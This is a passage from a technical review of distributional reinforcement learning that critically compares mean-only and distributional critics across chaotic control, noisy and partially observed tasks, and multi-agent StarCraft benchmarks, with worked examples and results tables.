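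Rudd-Jones and colleagues try to explain the advantage with two theorems about smoothness. The first concerns single trajectories. Suppose that the distance between two nearby states grows by at most a factor K per step, and that moving one unit changes the reward by at most one. The returns over T steps then differ by at most the starting distance times

1 + γK + (γK)² + … + (γK)^(T−1).

With K = 2, γ = 0.99 and 20 steps, this factor is about 875,000.

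The second theorem limits how much the return distributions of two states can differ. It assumes that the Wasserstein distance between the states' next-state distributions is at most L times the distance between the states. If γL is below 1, the return distributions differ by at most 1/(1 − γL) times the distance between the states. With L = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, that factor is about 9.

The factor of 9 limits average returns as well as return distributions, so the gap between 875,000 and 9 isn't a difference between the two kinds of critic. A mean-only critic predicts an average over trajectories, not the return of a single trajectory, and the averages of two distributions can't differ by more than the Wasserstein distance between them. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their theorem doesn't imply that average returns are unsmooth. The first theorem also gives only an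 upper limit, so it doesn't prove that any actual return is that sensitive.

The assumption behind the second theorem also excludes pure chaos. In a deterministic system that the agent observes exactly, every state has a single next state, so L equals K and the condition fails whenever γK is above 1. The theorem applies only if noise or imprecise observation blurs the next state, which Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue is usually the case in real tasks. Their proof also assumes that the agent takes the same next action in two neighbouring states, but a greedy agent such as QR-DQN may take different ones.

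The remaining claim is that the distributional loss is easier to optimise. The evidence comes from measuring errors and gradients after training on the logistic map, a one-line formula that produces chaotic sequences. DQN's errors had sharp spikes, and the size of its gradients varied widely, falling as low as 10⁻⁷. QR-DQN's errors were smoother, and its gradients stayed within a narrower range.

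These measurements have other possible explanations. A squared-error gradient shrinks in proportion to the error, so a tiny gradient may just mean that DQN's prediction was accurate at that point. The listed settings also include a Huber threshold for QR-DQN but not for DQN. Training DQN with the same threshold, or with the HL-Gauss loss, would show whether the smoother training requires a distribution.

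#### Four control problems

The benchmark included two kinds of task. In the logistic map and a two-dimensional relative called the Ikeda map, the agent makes small adjustments to the formula to hold the system at an unstable fixed point, so success removes most of the chaos. In the other two tasks, a weak swimmer has to use the currents of a chaotic flow to reach a goal, and the agent can't make the flow less chaotic. One flow is the double gyre, a two-dimensional model of ocean currents, and the other is the three-dimensional ABC flow.

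Rudd-Jones and colleagues ran each algorithm six times. QR-DQN's gains over DQN were small or inconsistent on the two maps. The gains were clearer in the two flows, where QR-DQN eventually learned better policies, although its early training on the double gyre was unstable. We would expect this pattern if learning distributions helps when returns stay unpredictable. But there were only two tasks of each kind, so other differences between the maps and the flows could also explain the pattern.

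PPO's results weaken the case for learning distributions. PPO reached its final performance in about a fifth of the time that DQN and QR-DQN needed, and it had the highest return on every task except the logistic map. Its critic predicts only the average return, so learning only the average can't explain DQN's weaker results. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest that PPO benefits from choosing actions at random from a bell curve, because the average return then changes gradually as the policy changes. In a chaotic task, it is worth trying a smoother policy before replacing the critic.

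### Learning how returns change with the action

Return distributions may also help in continuous control. An actor improves its actions by following the slope of the critic's prediction, but a critic can predict returns fairly well and still get the slope wrong.

MAGE, an existing mean-only method, deals with this by training the critic on slopes as well as returns. It learns a model of the environment and uses it to calculate the slope, which is how much a small change in the action would change the target. In a random environment, that slope is random too. Suppose a robot's return is −(a − w)², where a is its action and w is a gust of wind, equally likely to be 1 or −1. At a = 0 the slope is 2w, so it is 2 or −2. The average slope is 0, and a = 0 is the best action. But if four samples happen to give a slope of 2 three times and −2 once, the critic learns a slope of 1 and pushes the robot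 away from the best action.

*Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) trains a critic to predict the joint distribution of the return and its slope. The critic takes random noise as an extra input, and each draw of noise gives one possible return and slope. A second network, the world model, generates the random next states and rewards used to compute target draws, and training makes the critic's draws resemble them. The distribution affects how the critic learns, but the actor still follows the slope of the average return.

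The experiments compared the new method with four baselines on six simulated robots, using ten runs each. The baselines were a standard mean-only agent (TD3) with a Huber loss, MAGE, an implicit quantile critic, and a particle critic that learned returns without slopes. Without added noise, the new method only matched the baselines. The experiments then tested two kinds of noise. One rescaled all of a robot's observations by a random factor in each episode, and the other disturbed its positions and velocities at every step. Under each kind, the new method did best on three of the six tasks, and its gains tended to be largest on the more complex robots.

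These results fit better than the Atari results with the idea that distributions help in random environments, because the advantage appeared only with noise. But the two methods differ in several ways. MAGE uses a Huber loss, while the new method compares sets of samples. To correct overoptimistic predictions, MAGE takes the lower of two critics' predictions, while the new method pools samples from two critics and discards the highest 25 percent. Debes and Tuytelaars found that removing these corrections hurt performance considerably, so a better correction could account for some of the gain.

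A simpler experiment by Debes and Tuytelaars shows more directly what the distribution might contribute. They trained networks on a random curve, y = k sin(x), where k was equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. With a constant supply of new data, ordinary regression estimated the average slightly better than the distributional model did. With a small fixed dataset, regression overfitted and its predicted slopes became erratic, while the distributional model was affected much less.

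This suggests that the distribution partly guards against overfitting, which matters most when each situation has only a few examples. A mean-only learner has other safeguards, such as adding random noise to the inputs. In this experiment, noise also steadied the regression's slopes, but more noise biased them more.

The method based on the better-performing theory takes longer to train. On the most complex robot, 1,000 training iterations took 62.5 seconds with the version that has a convergence guarantee, 40 seconds with a version that lacks it, and 30.3 seconds with TD3. All the methods made ten critic updates per environment step, so the extra time accumulates.

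### Better distributions without better returns

If an agent benefits from knowing the return distribution, one might expect a more accurate distribution to produce a better policy. Haußmann and Kandemir measured distribution accuracy and policy performance on four simulated robots without added noise. To measure accuracy, they froze each trained policy, recorded its actual returns, and computed the Wasserstein distance between those returns and the critic's predicted distribution after removing any difference in their averages. They then divided this distance by the standard deviation of the actual returns. A score of 0 means the two distributions match perfectly in shape.

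| Robot | Return: mean-only SAC | Return: implicit quantiles | Return: new critic | Shape error: implicit quantiles | Shape error: new critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,014 | 9,219 | 8,720 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Walker2d | 5,372 | 5,083 | 5,514 | 3.99 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 2,187 | 2,019 | 2,187 | 10.36 | 2.25 |
| Ant | 2,426 | 2,411 | 2,429 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The new critic estimated the return distribution with less error than implicit quantiles did on every robot, but its returns were no better overall than SAC's. On HalfCheetah, SAC scored higher than the new critic, although their uncertainty intervals overlap. The clearest example is Hopper, where a particle critic had a shape error of 21.26, more than nine times the new critic's, yet its return of 2,180 was almost the same. With only five to ten runs per method, small differences in return could be due to chance. Accuracy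 might also matter more on noisier tasks.

Neither set of robot experiments included HL-Gauss or any other mean-only critic with a cross-entropy loss, so they can't show whether the loss alone would be enough in continuous control. Results from a different robot task suggest that it can help a lot. Farebrother and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter network to pick up 17 kinds of kitchen object with a simulated arm, using 500,000 recorded attempts. Replacing squared error with HL-Gauss raised peak performance by 67 percent and sped up learning. That agent learned values for each dimension of an action in turn, so the result may not carry over to an actor trained with the critic's gradient.

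## Deal with noisy observations and hidden state

State aliasing can give a learned return distribution two peaks. Bellemare and colleagues found this in C51's predictions for *Pong* over five consecutive frames around a reward. The two peaks seem to reflect uncertainty about whether the reward had already come. The agent's input leaves out past rewards, so it kept predicting the reward even after receiving it.

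This ambiguity probably does the agent little harm, because the best move should be the same whether or not the game has registered the point. Aliasing does much more harm when the best action depends on the hidden state.

### Two rooms that look the same

Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in either of the two identical-looking rooms described earlier, but now has two actions. In each room, one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives 0, and the rewarded action differs between the rooms.

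| Action | Room 1 | Room 2 | Return if the room is unknown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 0 or 10, equally likely | 5 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 0 or 10, equally likely | 5 |

A perfect distributional critic learns the same two-peaked distribution for both actions. This distribution describes the ambiguity correctly, but the agent still earns 5 on average. A risk-averse agent does no better, because the actions tie under any rule that uses only their return distributions.

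Information about the room is worth much more. If a sign in the corridor shows which room comes next, an agent that remembers it earns 10 every time. If the sign is right 80 percent of the time, the agent earns 8 on average by trusting it. An agent with memory can achieve both results with a mean-only critic.

Without memory, even the learned distribution depends on how often the agent reaches each room. If a new route takes the agent to room 1 nine times out of ten, the return for going left becomes 10 with probability 0.9, although neither room has changed.

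### Planning with beliefs

When one observation doesn't identify the state, the best action can depend on the whole history of observations and actions. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the belief, the probability of each state given that history, is an equivalent basis for choosing. An agent with a model of the environment can update its belief after each action a and observation o:

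new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s,

where the sum runs over the possible previous states s, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

One of Preuett and colleagues' test problems has two states, only one of which gives a reward. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is with probability 0.9, and a sensor reports the correct state with probability 0.6. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is in the rewarding state, stays, and gets a report that it is there. Its belief rises to 0.6. If it stays again, the chance that it has moved lowers the belief to 0.58, and a second report of the rewarding state raises it to about 0.67. Memory helps with a noisy sensor because it lets the agent combine weak evidence from several reports.

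Classical planners store an alpha-vector for each plan, and the vector lists the plan's average return from every state. In the two rooms, the alpha-vector for going left is (10, 0) and the one for going right is (0, 10). If the agent believes it is in room 1 with probability b, the plans are worth 10b and 10(1 − b), and it chooses the plan with the larger value. The value is therefore a V-shaped function of b, with a minimum of 5 at b = 0.5 and a maximum of 10 at b = 0 and b = 1.

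Preuett and colleagues replace each average in the alpha-vector with a return distribution and call the result a psi-vector. If the agent believes with probability 0.8 that it is in room 1, mixing the distributions for going left gives a return of 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The planner still compares the averages, 8 and 2, so it makes the same choice as before.

#### What the convergence proofs cover

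Any problem with hidden state becomes an ordinary decision problem if we treat the belief as the state. The earlier contraction argument for a fixed policy then applies.

Preuett and colleagues assume a single optimal policy when the planner improves its policy as it goes. Their proof requires the best action to be strictly better than the next best at every possible belief. Once the errors in the estimated average returns are smaller than half the narrowest gap between those two actions, the planner always picks the best action, and the result for fixed policies applies.

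Taken literally, this assumption limits the proof to problems in which the same action is best whatever the agent believes, where an agent has no need to track its belief. Average returns change continuously with the belief, so whenever different actions are best at different beliefs, two of them must tie for best somewhere in between, as the actions in the two rooms do at a belief of 0.5. The averages still converge without the assumption, but tied actions can have different return distributions, so the predicted distribution may keep switching between those distributions.

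#### Point-based value iteration

Planning for every possible belief is usually intractable, so point-based value iteration works with a fixed, finite set of beliefs. It repeats three steps:

1. For each action and possible observation, work out what every stored plan would be worth if the agent followed it from the next step on.
2. At each belief in the set, choose the best stored plan to follow each observation, and add up the results to get the value of each action.
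3. Keep the vector of the best action at that belief.

The distributional version does the same with psi-vectors and projects the results onto a grid of 51 returns. The two planners reached almost the same average returns but had very different running times.

| Test problem | Mean-only planner | Distributional planner |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a key and a locked door | 0.014 s | 54.8 s |
| Two states, fixed rewards | 0.083 s | 0.397 s |
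| Two states, random rewards | 0.075 s | 214 s |

The last row comes from another version of the same work, Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad (2025), *Provable Distributional Value Iteration under Partial Observability*. That version also compares the planner's predicted return distributions with the actual returns from 5,000 simulated runs for each of 20 beliefs. The predictions were close, with a largest normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.036.

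The locked-door problem is a weak test of planning under uncertainty because the agent knew where it started and had perfect models of its movements and sensors, and each of the ten beliefs in the set put all its probability on one state. Only the two-state problems involved real doubt about the state. Preuett and colleagues say they wanted to check correctness, not to improve performance.

### Adding memory to a learned critic

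Computing exact beliefs requires a model and often takes too much computation, so deep agents usually learn a summary of the history instead. A recurrent network maintains this summary as a list of numbers that it passes from each step to the next. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) added an LSTM, a common type of recurrent layer, to a mean-only Q-network. Making such a network distributional requires changing only the output layer and loss. The network then predicts the distribution of the return Z(h, a), where h is its summary of the history, and trains on the target r + γZ(h′, a′).

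Replaying stored experience is harder, because a single transition doesn't include the history that led up to it. The 2015 paper describes two solutions. The agent can replay whole episodes from the beginning, or it can start at a random point with its memory set to zero. The second method makes it harder to learn connections over long periods.

A later agent, R2D2, stores short sequences together with the network's memory at the time. *Acme* (2020), which describes a software framework for such agents, notes that the stored memories become outdated as the network changes. R2D2 therefore runs the network through the first part of each sequence without learning from it, to refresh the memory. This works the same way whether the agent learns averages or distributions.

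Memory also changes the return distribution a critic has to learn. If the sign in the corridor is reliable and the agent remembers it, each action in the two rooms has only one possible return, so a distributional critic has no spread to learn. If much of the spread comes from aliasing, good memory may reduce any advantage a distributional critic had.

In some tasks, memory can determine whether an agent succeeds. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) trained uncrewed aircraft to avoid other aircraft using PPO, whose critic estimates only the average return. Without memory, the agent's success rate levelled off at about 10 percent with three intruders. With an LSTM, it passed the required 75 percent at every stage of training and reached the final setting with ten intruders. The researchers could also recover the distance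 to the nearest intruder from the network's memory, which suggests that the agent was tracking relevant information.

An agent can sometimes handle hidden state without a recurrent network if its input includes past measurements and actions. In *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Zhang (2023) trained a controller to reduce the drag on a square block in a simulated flow. With sensors only on the block, the controller reduced drag about half as much as it did with sensors in the wake. Adding past measurements and actions to its input brought its performance close to that of the controller with wake sensors. They used both SAC, which learns only average returns, and Truncated Quantile Critics, which learns return distributions. The improvement supports using the history, but it doesn't show that either critic made better use of it.

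Separating the effect of memory from the effect of learning a return distribution requires four agents, with distributional and mean-only critics each trained with and without memory. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) provides suitable pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the agent sees the full state. It also reports that memory can bias comparisons of returns, and that networks with memory sometimes assign value to irrelevant parts of the history. A distributional agent with memory might therefore beat or lose to a mean-only agent without memory for reasons unrelated to the distribution.

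### Drones and boats with limited sensors

In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023) trained a 27.5-gram drone to fly to a goal among obstacles. Its four lasers pointed in fixed directions, so it missed any obstacle between the beams. The study compared DQN, which learns only average returns, with implicit quantile networks, which learn distributions, under different attitudes to risk. None of the agents had memory. A cautious agent averaged only the worst part of each predicted distribution, such as the worst quarter. Another adjusted its caution during flight, increasing it when the lower half of its predicted returns spread out.

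The table shows simulated results with 12 obstacles, from 100 random layouts.

| Agent | Reached goal | Collided | Average return | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 56% | 39% | 17.2 | 8.3 s |
| Quantiles, acting on the average | 57% | 41% | 16.3 | 8.1 s |
| Quantiles, worst quarter | 67% | 25% | 21.6 | 13.2 s |
| Quantiles, adaptive caution | 70% | 15% | 24.9 | 11.8 s |

Learning the distribution made no clear difference when the agent acted on averages. The standard error of each success rate is about 5 percentage points, far more than the gap between the first two agents, whose success rates were also close with 2 and 6 obstacles. The gains came from using the distribution to choose actions. But the quantile network learned from flights at many levels of caution, so these results don't directly compare DQN with a quantile agent trained only to maximise the average.

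Caution also raised the average return, which is odd because an agent that acts on averages already tries to maximise it. Caution shouldn't help an agent that predicts those averages accurately and sees the full state. A plausible explanation is that careful flying made up for obstacles the lasers missed.

In real flights through the most complex course, the agent that acted on averages crashed in all three runs, while the adaptive agent and a very cautious one each completed all three. None of the agents could escape a U-shaped obstacle. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because the agents had rarely encountered that shape in training. Their lack of memory may also have contributed, because an agent without memory chooses the same action whenever its readings are the same, even if that action has just failed.

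In *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied uncrewed boats whose sensor noise varied with weather and sea conditions. They say that severe noise sharply reduces the performance of existing distributional navigation methods. Their own method sorts experience by type of noise and trains an implicit quantile network to reduce its loss on the worst group. It improved the success rate by 13.51 percent over the next-best method. The new part is the focus on the worst group, which a designer could also use with a mean-only loss.

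### Training with noisy observations

The most direct evidence on observation noise comes from Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*. Throughout training, they added either random noise drawn from a bell curve or adversarial noise computed to mislead the agent. They then reported each agent's robustness ratio, which is its final return with noise divided by its return without noise.

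Each agent had 200 runs on CartPole but only 3 on the Atari game *Breakout*. The number after each type of noise is the standard deviation if the noise is random, or the largest change allowed to any input if it is adversarial.

| Robustness ratio (%) | DQN | QR-DQN | C51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, random 0.05 | 44.2 | 54.5 | 67.0 |
| CartPole, random 0.1 | 28.6 | 43.4 | 47.3 |
| *Breakout*, random 0.01 | 59.1 | 81.1 | 146.5 |
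| *Breakout*, random 0.05 | about 0 | 73.1 | 88.7 |
| CartPole, adversarial 0.05 | 34.8 | 26.0 | 75.6 |
| CartPole, adversarial 0.1 | 18.6 | 24.8 | 70.6 |
| *Breakout*, adversarial 0.0005 | 29.8 | 107.1 | 61.0 |
| *Breakout*, adversarial 0.001 | about 0 | 132.6 | 6.3 |

Both distributional agents kept more of their performance than DQN in all four tests with random noise. The results with adversarial noise are less consistent. QR-DQN did worse than DQN in one CartPole test. In the last *Breakout* test, C51 almost collapsed, while QR-DQN scored higher than it had without noise. Sun and colleagues suggest that some noise can help exploration, but with only three runs, chance could also explain much of the *Breakout* differences.

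QR-DQN also had higher ratios than DQN on MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and on the Atari game *Qbert*. With random noise, QR-DQN's ratio was 79.0 percent on MountainCar, against 32.4 percent for DQN, and 34.5 percent on *Qbert*, against 10.8 percent for DQN. Sun and colleagues had searched over settings and used just two quantiles for QR-DQN on MountainCar. Two quantiles capture very little of a distribution's shape, so a detailed picture of the returns can't explain the MountainCar result.

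On simulated robots under adversarial noise, they compared SAC with a version that has a C51 critic. On Ant, a four-legged robot, SAC's ratio was about 0 at every noise level, while the distributional version's ratio was 74.0 percent at the lowest level and 20.5 percent at the highest. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the two had almost equal ratios at the lower noise level, 92.1 and 91.8 percent.

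#### Noise on only one side of the update

In these main experiments, only the current observation was noisy during learning. The agent computed the target from a clean next observation. A faulty sensor would normally affect both observations, since the next one becomes the current one a step later.

This difference can decide whether learning is stable. Suppose a state always leads back to itself with a reward of 0, so its true value is 0. A linear critic predicts w times the sensor reading, where w is a positive weight, and γ is 0.99. If the sensor shows 0.95 for the current prediction but the correct reading of 1 for the target, the prediction is 0.95w and the target is 0.99w. The target is always higher, so w grows without limit. If the sensor shows 0.95 both times, the target is about 0.94w, and w shrinks towards 0.

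Sun and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear critics. When the same error affects both observations, mean-only learning converges under the same condition as without noise, but an error in only one of them adds another condition. They also repeated the deep-learning experiments with noise on both observations, and both DQN and QR-DQN converged on CartPole, MountainCar, *Breakout* and *Qbert*, to levels that depended on the strength of the noise. DQN's collapse on *Breakout* is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave with an ordinary noisy sensor.

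Their theory for the tabular case doesn't favour learning distributions either. For a fixed policy and random noise, they prove that both kinds of learner have contractive updates. If a sensor mistakes one state for another 10 percent of the time, the agent takes the other state's action 10 percent of the time. The noise acts like extra randomness in the policy, and either learner can evaluate the resulting policy.

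### Do the smaller gradients need a distribution?

Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage of distributional learning to its gradients. For a linear critic trained with squared error, the gradient with respect to the observed features has size

|target − prediction| × ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the size of the critic's weights. A badly corrupted observation can make the error, and therefore this gradient, arbitrarily large. For C51's cross-entropy loss, the gradient is, apart from its sign,

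Σ (pᵢ − fᵢ) wᵢ,

where pᵢ and fᵢ are the target and predicted probabilities of grid value i, and wᵢ is the list of weights that produces its score. The difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. With k grid values and weights no larger than l, the gradient is therefore at most kl, however strong the noise. A tighter bound is 2l, because the differences between two sets of probabilities add up to at most 2 in absolute value.

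This argument also applies to some mean-only learners. The proof requires softmax outputs and target probabilities that sum to 1, but the target doesn't have to be a return distribution. HL-Gauss meets both conditions, so the same bound applies to it. The Huber loss also limits the gradient. The table gives the gradient for weights of size 1 and a Huber threshold of 1.

| Loss | Error of 0.5 | Error of 100 |
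|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.5 | 100 |
| Huber | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy, with C51 or HL-Gauss targets | at most 2 | at most 2 |

The bound also doesn't support a claim about training, because it limits the gradient with respect to the observation, while training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. In the linear case, the cross-entropy gradient for wᵢ is the difference in probabilities multiplied by the observed features, so it still grows with the size of a corrupted reading. The squared-error gradient grows faster, because a larger reading also produces a larger error. With a weight of 1 and a target of 0, raising the reading from 1 to 10 raises the squared-error gradient from 1 to 100. The cross-entropy gradient for each score's weight can't exceed the reading, so its limit rises only from 1 to 10.

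The measurements partly support the explanation. On Ant and the humanoid, the C51 critic had smaller gradients than SAC's critic. But SAC's gradients exploded on the humanoid at one noise level, and its robustness ratios there were still close to those of the distributional version, so large gradients don't always ruin performance. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that other factors, such as better features, may contribute. Their experiments didn't include a mean-only agent with a cross-entropy loss, which would have been the most informative comparison.

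A mean-only agent can also become more robust without changing its loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three simulated robots with noisy observations. They suspected that networks fit early, noisy experience too closely and then lose plasticity, the ability to keep fitting new targets. One remedy they tried was resetting the networks' weights every 200,000 steps over a million steps of training.

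Resets improved performance on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest, and their relative advantage grew with observation noise. Part of this growth may come from how Bordne and Biedenkapp scaled the scores. They measured each method against the best result at the same noise level, so a 50-point lead counts as 10 percent when the achievable range is 500 points and as 50 percent when noise cuts the range to 100. They also did only five runs per setting, and on one of the harder tasks the advantage disappeared at a noise level of 0.05.

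In the most difficult settings, they found that the main failure was runaway value predictions, more than a gradual loss of plasticity. A fixed grid, as used in C51 and HL-Gauss, prevents this failure because the predicted average can't leave the grid's range. QR-DQN lacks this protection because its return values can move freely.

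## Use return distributions with several agents

Suppose two robots have to lift a table together. The team earns 10 if both lift and 0 if only one does. If its teammate picks actions at random, a robot that lifts gets 0 or 10 with equal chance. The outcome looks random to that robot, although the table and the robots' bodies are perfectly predictable. The odds also change as the teammate learns. Once the teammate lifts 95 percent of the time, lifting returns 9.5 on average instead of 5, but a critic trained on all the experience so far predicts something in between.

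A second difficulty, described in *DFAC Framework* (Sun, Lee and Lee, 2021), is that a shared reward can credit the wrong agent. (This is not the Sun group that tested noisy observations.) A robot that stands idle while its teammate scores may learn that standing idle earns a reward. Both problems get worse when a robot can't see what its teammate is doing.

### Train together, act alone

In the simplest approach, independent Q-learning, each agent learns its own Q values and treats the others as part of the environment. At the other extreme, a single network chooses the whole team's actions. This avoids the problem of teammates changing their behavior as they learn, but ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, and the network needs every agent's observations in one place.

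In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learner can use all the agents' observations and actions during training, but each agent then acts on its own history of observations. Because the learner has access to the joint action, it doesn't have to treat the teammate's current choice as random. A critic for the table task can store 10 for "both lift" and 0 for "one lifts". The teammate's later choices can still make the return vary.

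The agents must be able to act alone after this training, so many methods factorise the team's value. Each agent gets its own utility function, which scores its actions, and a formula combines the utilities into a prediction of the team's return. Only the team's reward trains them, so a utility isn't a prediction of what one agent will earn. VDN (value decomposition network) adds the utilities:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_K,

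where K is the number of agents. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function M(Q₁, …, Q_K), which never decreases when one of the utilities increases. Both formulas guarantee that if each agent picks the action with its own highest utility, the team gets the joint action with the highest predicted value. Researchers call this the individual-global-max condition.

The guarantee limits what VDN and QMIX can represent. Suppose the team also earns 3 if neither robot lifts. A robot should then lift only if its teammate lifts. VDN and QMIX can't represent this, because in both formulas a robot's higher-utility action is at least as good as the other, whatever its teammate does. QPLEX, a later method, can represent any task in which suitable utilities would lead the agents to the best joint action.

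### How distributions break the condition

Replacing the averages in VDN with distributions causes no trouble, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In QMIX, the mixing function can distort the distributions and change which action looks best. Sun and colleagues prove this with a single agent and an exponential mixing function. One action always has a utility of 2, and the other has a utility of 0 or 3 with equal chance, which averages 1.5. After mixing, the first action is worth e² ≈ 7.39, while the second averages (e⁰ + e³)/2 ≈ 10.54, so the second now looks better.

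The same thing can happen with two agents. Suppose agent 1 can play safe, which always gives a utility of 6, or take a risk, which gives either 0 or 10. Agent 2 can help, which gives a utility of 2, or wait, which gives 1. The mixing function adds the two utilities, squares the sum and divides the result by 10.

| Joint action | Mix the averages | Mix the distributions, then average | Team returns under DFAC |
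|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, help | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Safe, wait | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Risk, help | 4.9 | 7.4 | −0.1 or 9.9 |
| Risk, wait | 3.6 | 6.1 | −1.4 or 8.6 |

Agent 1 acts on its own averages, 6 for safe and 5 for risk, so it plays safe. That is the right choice if the team's value comes from mixing the averages. If the team mixes whole distributions, the best joint action is "risk, help", with a value of 7.4, but agent 1 won't choose its part. The critic then builds its targets from a joint action that the agents don't take.

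DFAC (distributional value function factorisation) avoids this by handling the average and the shape separately:

Z_team = M(Q₁, …, Q_K) + (Z₁ − Q₁) + … + (Z_K − Q_K).

Zₖ is agent k's utility distribution and Qₖ is its average. The first term is the mean-only formula. The remaining terms each average 0, so they add spread without changing the average. For "risk, help", the average is (5 + 2)²/10 = 4.9, and agent 1's utility lies 5 above or below its own average, which gives −0.1 or 9.9. "Safe, help" is again the best joint action, and each agent finds its own action in that pair independently.

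DFAC works with any factorisation that meets the condition. The distributional versions of VDN, QMIX and QPLEX are DDN, DMIX and DPLEX. Each can represent exactly the same average returns as its mean-only counterpart, so any difference in play must come from how the networks learn. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes predicting the shape of the return distribution as an auxiliary task that helps the network learn better features.

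### Adding the agents' quantiles

The formula does not specify how to combine the agents' random deviations from their average returns. DFAC normally uses a quantile mixture, which adds quantiles at the same cumulative probability. For example, the 0.25 quantile of the team's deviation from its average is the sum of the 0.25 quantiles of the agents' deviations from theirs.

The quantile mixture treats luck as fully shared, so all the agents do well or badly together. If two agents each have a utility of 0 or 10 with equal chance, the mixture gives the team 0 or 20 with equal chance. If their luck were independent, the team would get 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Both distributions average 10, but the mixture's variance is 100 instead of 50. The mixture overstates the spread more as the team grows, and for 27 similar agents with independent luck, its standard deviation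 is about five times too large. An agent that acts on averages can tolerate this, but a team that wants to avoid bad outcomes might become far too cautious.

The alternative is to assume independence and compute the distribution of the sum, which suits categorical representations. With K agents, n grid values and a projection back onto the grid after each agent is added, this takes on the order of K × n² steps, or K × n log n with a faster algorithm. Adding n quantiles per agent takes only K × n steps.

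A two-step game from the 2021 paper shows how the quantile mixture combines the agents' utilities. Agent 1's first move decides whether the team plays a game with a fixed reward of 7 or one with random rewards. The best joint action in the random game has an average reward of 8, with a variance of 29. DMIX learned averages of 7.01 and 8.14 for the two games and chose the random one. For the best joint action there, the agents' utilities had variances of 6.81 and 5.87. If the utilities were independent, the team's variance would be about 12.7. The mixture instead adds their standard deviations, 2.61 + 2.42 = 5.03, which gives a variance of 25.3.

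The 2023 paper uses a one-step game in which two agents each have three actions and some payoffs are random. Both agents chose actions at random during 20,000 training episodes. The table gives the average errors over all joint actions, then the return of the learned policy.

| Mean-only → distributional | Error in average return | Wasserstein error | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN → DDN | 6.91 → 6.50 | 7.01 → 6.50 | 6 → 6 |
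| QMIX → DMIX | 4.86 → 3.76 | 4.92 → 4.58 | 6 → 6 |
| QPLEX → DPLEX | 0.10 → 0.06 | 1.47 → 0.24 | 8 → 8 |

The distributional versions predicted returns more accurately, but none found a better policy. Policy quality depended on whether the factorisation could represent the game. A categorical version of DPLEX did worse than QPLEX, with an error of 0.33 in the average and a return of only 6. Sun and colleagues suspect that the projection and the way this version combines the agents' distributions caused the worse results.

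### StarCraft battles

Most of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. The team earns reward for damage, kills and victory. Sun and colleagues compared independent Q-learning (IQL) and the three factorisation methods with their distributional versions, which are based on implicit quantile networks. They trained every method for 8 million steps with five random seeds, on the benchmark's five hardest maps and six harder ones of their own.

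The table shows median win rates in percent, with the mean-only agent's rate before the arrow. Most map names give the units on each side, so in 6h_vs_8z, 6 hydralisks fight 8 zealots. The researchers made the last six maps themselves.

| Map | IQL → distributional | VDN → DDN | QMIX → DMIX | QPLEX → DPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 → 0 | 0 → 84 | 13 → 49 | 0 → 44 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 30 → 62 | 89 → 94 | 67 → 91 | 84 → 91 |
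| MMM2 | 69 → 85 | 89 → 97 | 92 → 95 | 97 → 97 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 2 → 6 | 63 → 91 | 85 → 85 | 78 → 91 |
| corridor | 85 → 92 | 85 → 95 | 38 → 90 | 75 → 81 |
| 6h_vs_9z | – | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_4s6z | – | 47 → 90 | 0 → 84 | 0 → 0 |
| MMM2, 4 enemy marauders | – | 13 → 57 | 30 → 63 | 47 → 50 |
| MMM2, 9 enemy marines | – | 75 → 90 | 89 → 92 | 91 → 91 |
| 26m_vs_30m | – | 23 → 68 | 63 → 82 | 78 → 59 |
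| corridor, 2 zealots | – | 0 → 41 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 |

Before rounding, the distributional agent did better in 30 of the 38 comparisons, tied in 6 and did worse in 2. Some of the gains are tiny, but several turn an agent that rarely wins into one that usually wins. The clearest loss is DPLEX's drop from 78 to 59 percent on 26m_vs_30m. The 2023 paper reuses the 2021 win rates for the first three pairs on the first five maps, so its agreement with the 2021 paper isn't a replication.

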